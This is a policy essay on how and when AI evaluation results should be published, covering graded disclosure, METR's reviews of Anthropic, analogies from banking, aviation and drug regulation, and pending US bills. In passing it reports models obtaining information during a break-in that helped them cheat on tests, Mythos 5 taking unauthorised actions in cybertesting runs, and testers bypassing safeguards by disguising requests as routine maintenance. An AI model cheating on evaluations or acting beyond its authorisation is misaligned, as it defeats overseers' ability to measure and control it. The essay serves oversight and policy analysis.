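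ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department for the international network of testing institutes, recommends keeping part of each test private. Testers can then use the private part to check the public part. If they publish 100 tasks chosen at random from 400, and a later model solves 80% of the public tasks but only 55% of the private ones, the gap is about five times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

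The guidance warns that testers may have to withhold a large share of the tasks, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. How much to withhold is still debated.

Testers can publish a model's score while keeping the questions secret. ISED suggests that testers describe how they built and checked a secret set of questions, and perhaps add invented examples. Keeping questions from the public doesn't fully protect them. When testers send questions to a closed model, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so the testers need a promise that nobody will train on them. The models under test can also obtain information that nobody gave them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, they obtained information that helped them cheat.

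### Results that go out of date

A developer may change a model between an early test and its release, so publishing the early result can mislead customers. For example, testers might get an unreleased model to comply with 40% of malicious requests, and the developer might then add a filter that cuts this to 2%. An early result can also be too reassuring. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested failed to complete one of two simulated attacks, but a newer version did so about a month later.

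Clear labels solve most of this problem. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that developers report results from before and after they add safeguards, and how well the safeguards withstand attacks. In the invented case, a report could give 40% before safeguards, 2% after and, say, 30% when testers attacked the filter. The third figure is the most useful for judging what a determined attacker could do.

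Testers can also publish a provisional result if they explain how little it proves. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It published the result and said that it had not found one, so readers could treat the result as a minimum.

Governments still have a good reason to wait until a model's release day to publish test results. Before then, most readers can't use the model, and the report may reveal a product the developer hasn't announced. After release, an old result is a reason to rerun the test, and the public is better off with an old score than with only the developer's figures.

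### Errors that outsiders can find

Testers make mistakes that they have trouble noticing themselves. CAISI published its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro benchmark by benchmark, so readers could see how much the choice of benchmarks affected its conclusion that the model was eight months behind. If CAISI had published only the conclusion, readers would have had to take it on trust.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* shows how much an outsider can do with published results. It finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain in their reports why their results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe. It also says that the companies underestimated their models' abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. An outsider can find a gap in the reasoning from a summary, but needs the details of the method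 to tell whether the scores are too low.

A private reviewer can sometimes see those details. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It had access to unpublished material and concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support the claim. It criticized, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey.

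Preparing for an outside review can expose an error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company realised that its July search for break-ins had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR was to receive the transcripts privately, so this episode supports outside review more directly than publication.

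When review is private, the public can't tell a good reviewer from a friendly one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators who have to publish their evidence and methods also have to prove their competence to other scientists, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Cotra works with METR, so she is asking for scrutiny of her own colleagues. Her argument applies equally to government testers, whose superiors may prefer a particular answer.

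Publication can also prompt the developer to investigate. After UK AISI disclosed its July accident, Anthropic examined the transcripts and reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's headline count of 10 in 122 runs made the behaviour look much rarer than it was for that one model.

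### Buyers, defenders and legislators

A buyer can use a published result to avoid a model that is easy to hijack. Senator Budd made this argument about Chinese models, but it applies to any product. Buyers may read too much into small differences between scores, but testers can prevent much of this by printing the margin of error next to each score, as ISED recommends.

Defenders often need only a general warning. If a small company's security staff learn that a new model can break into a typical office network without help, they have a reason to install updates this week instead of next month, even if they never see the attack steps. The maker of a faulty program does need the technical details, but testers can send them privately.

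Legislators can get secret results in a closed briefing, so they may be able to do their job without publication. But they can't quote those results in a debate, and voters can't judge whether they drew the right conclusion. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a similar complaint about the White House framework in August 2026. She said that because neither the framework nor the evaluations were public, people "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

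Cotra adds that industry-wide safety standards depend on companies knowing what their competitors do. Legal and social obstacles make it very hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they mostly learn about each other from public documents.

### Favouritism and punishment

Publication also makes it harder for officials to favour one company or punish another. Suppose officials shut down a model that solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks but leave alone a rival that solves 62%. If both scores are public, officials have to explain why they treated the models differently. They may have a good reason, such as much weaker safeguards on the first model, but without the scores nobody would know to ask for it.

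When the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no results that outsiders could use to compare the jailbreak with weaknesses in rival products. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the department would have treated another company the same way.

However, officials can punish a company without imposing any restrictions, by publishing its bad results and no other company's. The American centre's series of reports on Chinese models shows how uneven publication can become. Publishing protects companies from favouritism only if officials test comparable models in the same way and publish the results on the same terms. Even then, officials may claim that secret evidence justified an exception.

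### Dividing one finding into parts

Most of these arguments concern different parts of a report, so officials can usually publish some parts and withhold others. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer.

In an invented example, a model succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 18 hours. The testers get past the model's safeguards by disguising their requests as routine maintenance. The model writes working code for the last part of the test, which copies a technique that an intelligence agency has secretly watched a foreign service use.

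| Part of the finding | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The score, the number of attempts, the model version and the human baseline | Everyone | At once, or on release day if the model is still unannounced |
| The way past the safeguards | The developer first, then everyone | At once for the developer; after the fix for the public |
| The attack steps and transcripts | Cleared readers, such as cyber defence agencies and allied testing institutes | As soon as they can store the material securely |
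| The working code and the intelligence behind the test | Nobody outside the few people who need them for defence | Never released |

A published score should include the number of attempts and the human baseline, neither of which would help anyone carry out the attack. Without the number of attempts, "the model completed the attack" could mean 4 successes in 10 or 4 in 1,000. If the model succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 17% to 69%. The human baseline shows how difficult the task was.

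Officials should still consider what readers could work out by combining details. Publishing the overall score would be safer than publishing a table of how often the model passed each stage, which might reveal where the simulated network was weakest or hint at the secret technique.

The delay in publishing the safeguard weakness needs a final date, or a developer that is slow to fix it could put off an embarrassing disclosure indefinitely. A rule might require publication 30 days after the fix, with a short notice after 120 days if there is still no fix. Customers would learn from the notice that a serious weakness remains, but not how to exploit it.

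Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme, because waiting until every downloaded copy is fixed could delay publication indefinitely. A delay would still give defenders time to prepare, but officials would have to base its length on how quickly defenders can act.

The third row of the table depends on the readers' security. *Expanding External Access* suggests removing sensitive details that aren't essential, limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using nondisclosure agreements. Leaks can be punished under these agreements but not undone, so each additional reader adds some risk. The fourth row should stay short, because if officials can move material into it without explanation, they will probably put embarrassing material there.

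### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 are a practical example of graded disclosure. They are private reviews, not official evaluations, but they deal with the same problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic lets outside evaluators see much of this material and publish their conclusions.

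Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and also has a full internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined the claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, that is, from the company's models acting against its intentions.

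Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that were not in the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last remark is valuable even though readers can't see the examples. From it, they learn that the public version makes the monitoring look better than it is. They couldn't have learned this from a verdict of "low risk" alone.

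The arrangement had weaknesses. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and their conclusions didn't change before publication. It is reassuring that Anthropic allowed such a critical review to be published, but a veto makes every published review harder to interpret, since the public may never hear of the ones a company blocks. The review was also fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report, so it would have missed anything Anthropic had left out of it.

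A second assessment, in November, had much better access but revealed less of its evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

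*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Internally, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's internal estimate, but many readers would have imagined a smaller number.

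The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such measures to decide when a model needs closer attention. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Withholding them may serve the public, since a faster race leaves less time for safety work. But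 a company would also want to hide such details from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat a private reviewer as a regulator, but they don't discredit the critical findings, which a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish.

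Better publication terms are possible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether redactions matter to their conclusions. It cites a case in which four developers gave METR unpublished information without requiring approval of its report. That report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

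A government could use the same method for a classified test. An outsider with a security clearance would read the full result, publish a verdict, and say publicly whether the secret material had changed it. The verdict would be worth less if the testing agency could veto it.

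## Ways to assign the power to publish, with examples from other fields

When only part of a test report will be published, somebody has to decide which part. That could be the agency that ran the test, the developer, a minister or the White House, a security agency, or an independent board. A legislature could also write the rule beforehand and leave disputes to a court.

### What each decision-maker knows and wants

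| Who decides | What it knows | What it gains from silence | What it gains from publicity | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agency | The test and its flaws | Developers' goodwill; cover for its own mistakes | Reputation and perhaps a bigger budget | Its superiors; outside researchers, if it publishes its methods |
| Developer, by consent | The product and the planned fixes | No lost sales or bad press | Free advertising from a good result | Almost nobody, unless a law bans misleading statements |
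| Minister or White House | Advice from every agency, but few technical details | No blame; favours to trade | Credit, or pressure on a disliked company | Legislators, voters and, slowly, courts |
| Security agency | Secret intelligence about attackers | Protected sources; perhaps a weakness to use itself | Better-prepared defenders | Cleared legislators and, rarely, judges |
| Independent board | Whatever the testers hand over | Very little | Its reputation, which rests on its reports | Courts; the legislature, through the budget |
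| Statute with a court | Only what its drafters foresaw, plus the evidence in each dispute | Nothing | Nothing | Higher courts; the legislature |

The testing agency is the best judge of what a score means, and outsiders can correct its mistakes with little effort if they can see its methods. Its main weakness in the United States and Britain is that it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

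Requiring the developer's consent to publish works worst for unfavorable test results, because the developer has the most to lose from them and can refuse. Still, officials need to consult the developer before they publish, since only the developer knows when a fix will be ready.

A president or minister can weigh a security risk against diplomatic and commercial costs, which a testing agency has no mandate to do. But politicians have friends and opponents in the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some AI developers made sizable donations to Trump or Trump-related projects while lobbying for exemptions. The donations don't show that money influenced any decision about a test, but outsiders can't rule out that influence when the White House withholds a result without giving reasons.

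A security agency may know that a foreign intelligence service already uses the technique a model has discovered. It may also want to use the technique itself. If it refuses to publish, few people have the clearance to check why.

An independent board has less reason to favour either side, but somebody appoints its members, and it depends on the testers for information. A statute needs exceptions because its drafters can't foresee every case. Judges can decide whether an exception applies, but they are slow and tend to defer to officials on national security.

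### Bank stress tests and secret bank ratings

Since 2009, the US Federal Reserve has tested whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and it usually publishes how each one did. Under the rules as they stood in 2025, the yearly test worked like this:

1. By 15 February, the Fed publishes an imaginary recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on.
2. In April, the banks send in data on their loans and investments.
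3. The Fed runs every bank through the same recession, using its own models.
4. By 30 June, it publishes each bank's projected losses and lowest capital ratio, which measures the bank's cushion against losses.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to publish at least a summary of its bank stress test results, so a bank with a bad result can't persuade officials to withhold the summary.

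Fed examiners also rate banks on matters such as management and access to cash. These ratings are secret, and a bank may not reveal even its own. The usual argument for secrecy is that a poor rating could start a run, in which depositors all withdraw their money at once and cause the failure of a bank that might have recovered.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) found unusually large share-price movements and more trading when the Federal Reserve published its bank stress test results, so investors evidently learned something from them. It is harder to show that publication made banks safer. Banks hold much more capital than in 2009, but the Fed also raised capital requirements.

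The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is an argument against secret ratings. The Fed disclosed afterward that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. If depositors had known, they might have withdrawn their money sooner, which would have protected them but perhaps made the bank fail earlier.

The public half of this system would suit AI. An agency could give every frontier model the same hacking test and publish all the scores on the same terms, which would prevent officials from reporting only on foreign models. Publishing once a year would be too slow, so the deadline would have to be set from each model's release. The agency also couldn't announce its tasks in advance, as the Fed does with its recession scenario, because developers could train their models on them.

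The argument for secret ratings is weaker for AI than for banks, because a bad rating can't destroy a model overnight the way a run can destroy a bank. Publishing a bad result could attract attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, but that justifies only a delay in publication.

### How US agencies decide about software flaws

US agencies sometimes discover a flaw in software that its maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. They decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

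The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with an interest then has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, a board decides by majority vote, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. The board's members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA.

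If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the software's maker should normally be told within seven business days. The board has to reconsider within a year if it decides to keep the flaw secret.

Governments could adopt the short deadlines and the shared vote for AI testing. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director decide when to share an assessment. A board would give a vote to the departments that help defend hospitals and banks.

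But "disclosure" here means telling the software's maker, and an AI model's developer often already knows the test result. Under the charter, a nondisclosure agreement can also prevent disclosure. If AI testers copied that exception, it could cover nearly every pre-deployment evaluation.

The evidence on results is thin because so much of it is classified. An unclassified summary reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate the proportion disclosed. The best-known case of a flaw kept secret predates the 2017 charter. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same weakness against computers that hadn't installed the fix,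 including many in British hospitals.

### Air-accident reports

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it, and the investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

After an accident involving a large aircraft, investigators send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days. Those countries, which include the manufacturer's, later get a draft of the final report and normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators can change the draft or attach the comments to it, but the countries can't veto it. The investigators should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If they can't, they should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident until it's ready.

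In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Like CAISI, it has no power to regulate the companies it examines, but the Transportation Department must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. The board keeps cockpit recordings secret but publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

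The NTSB reports that recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. Flying has become far safer, but better engines, training and regulation also contributed, so it's hard to isolate the effect of publication.

The system also has weaknesses. The airline association IATA found that only a little over half of the reports due on accidents from 2018 to 2023 had been published as the treaty requires. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair partway through a fixed term, so such terms gave less protection than they seemed to.

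For AI, this arrangement would suit incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. An independent board could publish a preliminary account within a month and attach the developer's objections to the final report. The arrangement suits routine tests less well, since developers may replace a model several times within 12 months.

### Drug rejection letters

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades it kept most of these letters confidential, and the public relied on whatever the company announced.

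Lurie and colleagues (2015), in the medical journal BMJ, compared 61 FDA letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the press release matched none of the FDA's points. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, but only one of the seven companies mentioned this in its press release.

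In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 old letters about products it had since approved. That September, it released 89 letters about products it had not approved and said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them. It blacks out trade secrets and personal information. It is too early to tell whether companies now run better trials or write more honest press releases.

This is probably the closest match to AI testing, because in both fields a government body reaches a conclusion about a private product and the company wants to summarise it. For example, UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra appeared in OpenAI's system card but not in the card's opening overview. The 2015 study suggests that such summaries are a poor substitute for the original, even when lives are at stake.

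But a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product, so it can't avoid publication by refusing to apply. An American AI developer can refuse a test and still release its model. The FDA's new practice is also only a policy, which a later commissioner could end.

### Plans to put the American testing centre in statute

The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill on 25 June 2026 that would give the testing centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the centre inside NIST, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year. The law would expire after five years.

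The bill's "Optional publication" clause would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", but would not require it. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term or grounds for dismissal, so a secretary who disliked a report could replace a director who wanted to release it. But the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which would make it hard for the secretary to hide a bad result from the rest of the government.

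The publication clause covers evaluations of American and foreign models but doesn't refer to the neighbouring provision on tests under voluntary agreements. The two provisions overlap, so the director could probably publish the results of a pre-release test, though a developer would have grounds to object.

Another, more problematic clause would bar officials from publishing information that a developer had shared or provided unless the developer consented. A score the centre calculates itself is arguably not such information, but the developer could reply that the centre got it by using a model the developer supplied. If that argument won, the developer could veto most results. Adding one sentence that excludes the centre's own findings from the clause would fix this.

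The centre may also lack the money to use its new power. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy and Defense departments have more experience with secret weapons work, but that experience might also lead them to publish less.

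Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a broader draft on 2 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the centre license private auditors and publish periodic summaries of their combined findings. These summaries would help legislators see trends, but a hospital choosing between two models would learn little from them. The draft had a similar consent clause.

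Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that perhaps the draft's most important advantage over state laws was that federal agencies could write detailed rules for auditors and for the minimum quality of developers' own reports. California's law sets no such minimum, and Bullock says xAI complies with it by publishing a cursory safety framework. Bullock still opposed the draft as written because it would have overridden too many state laws.

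The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, comes closer to a statute with court review. A large developer would have to publish its yearly audit, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The suspension order would have to state its basis, the developer could challenge it in federal court, and Congress would receive a copy.

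Anthropic had none of these protections when it lost its two models in June. But a copy sent to Congress isn't necessarily public, and neither this bill nor the other two House texts would require the government to publish its own tests.

Others want a new body. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently run the tests themselves or choose who does. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. The scale would tell the public what each level meant, but people would also need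 to know each model's level.

### OpenAI's plan and its critics

On 2 June 2026, the day of Executive Order 14409, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed federal rules requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment for it. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

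This would improve on current American practice, in which a developer can leave an official finding out of its system card. But the plan doesn't specify how much the developer has to disclose, or when, so the developer could publish the whole report or only one sentence of it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's paper exceeded expectations "a lot" but warned that the details of implementation would matter. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines those details in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows the paper's title, and is more critical. Khan argues that a "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one if the evaluator can't stop a release.

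Khan objects most strongly to the deadline, because the busier CAISI is, the more models would be released untested. Khan would prefer a limited extension. The deadline would also affect publication, because an unfinished test produces no findings to disclose. A developer could benefit from supplying its model late, unless the time limit began only once the testers had working access.

Khan also objects that OpenAI's grounds for redacting developers' safety reports could cover almost anything, and that nobody would settle disputes over them. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. This would also work for CAISI's findings, and would be easier because CAISI would already have the original.

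Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse a release. Khan says it resembles how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A power to block would give developers more reason to contest a bad result before it became final. But customers would notice if an expected model didn't arrive, so officials would find it hard to withhold the reason.

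### A presumption of publication

Under a presumption of publication, the testing agency has to publish a result by a fixed date unless somebody shows a good reason to withhold it. ITIF's proposal for South Korea's institute is a partial version of this rule, as are the quarterly reports that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends.

A full version could combine rules from the four other fields:

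- The agency publishes the score on the day of release, or 30 days after the test if the model is already on sale.
- A developer or security agency that objects must do so at least a week before that date, naming the passage and the harm it expects.
- A judge with a security clearance reads the passage in private and rules before the publication date, with one possible extension of two weeks.
- If a passage stays secret, the agency publishes a notice of who asked for that, on what ground, and when the judge will look at it again.

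A presumption of publication would mainly shift the burden of argument to the people who want secrecy. They know what is in the report, and they would have to persuade a judge. At present, people who want a result published have to persuade officials, often without knowing that the result exists.

The judge would still find it hard to overrule the NSA on a classified matter within a week. The notice therefore matters even when the government wins, because legislators could see from it that something was missing and ask for it in a closed briefing.

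### One model under three rules

In a hypothetical case, CAISSI finishes testing a closed American model on 1 March, two weeks before its planned release. The developer's previous model completed a simulated break-in on 2 of 20 attempts, and the new one completes it on 11 of 20. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The testers also find a way past the model's safeguards, which the developer fixes on 5 April.

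| Date | AI Security and Innovation Act | OpenAI's plan | Presumption of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, test ends | Nothing public, unless the director chooses; the director can warn the White House | Nothing public; the developer gets the findings and recommended fixes | Nothing public; objections are due by 8 March |
| 15 March, release | The scores, if the director chooses | Probably the developer's account of the findings and its response | Both models' scores and the number of attempts, or a notice that a judge has kept them secret |
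| 5 April, safeguard fixed | Nothing required | Nothing further required | Nothing yet |
| 5 May, 30 days after the fix | Nothing required | Nothing further required | A description of the safeguard weakness |

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the public might never learn about the jump from 2 to 11. Congress would get a yearly report on new capabilities that matter for national security, but the report wouldn't have to name the model. If the director wanted to publish the safeguard weakness, the developer could refuse consent for any part that relied on its description of the filters.

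Under OpenAI's plan, the public would probably learn something on release day. A candid developer would publish both scores, but a less candid one might write only that CAISSI had "observed improved cyber capabilities" and that the developer had strengthened its safeguards in response. That statement would be true, but it wouldn't much help a company decide how urgently to update its systems.

The plans differ even more if CAISSI finishes on 20 March, after its legal deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, the model would go on sale on 15 March with no official finding, and the developer might not have to disclose the late finding. Under the presumption, the scores would come out by 19 April, 30 days after the test.

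The presumption has a practical weakness in the United States, because a developer that expected a bad result could refuse to lend CAISSI the model before release. CAISSI would then have to buy access like any other customer, starting on 15 March, and defenders would lose their early warning. Congress could prevent this by combining the duty to publish with the mandatory test that OpenAI proposed.
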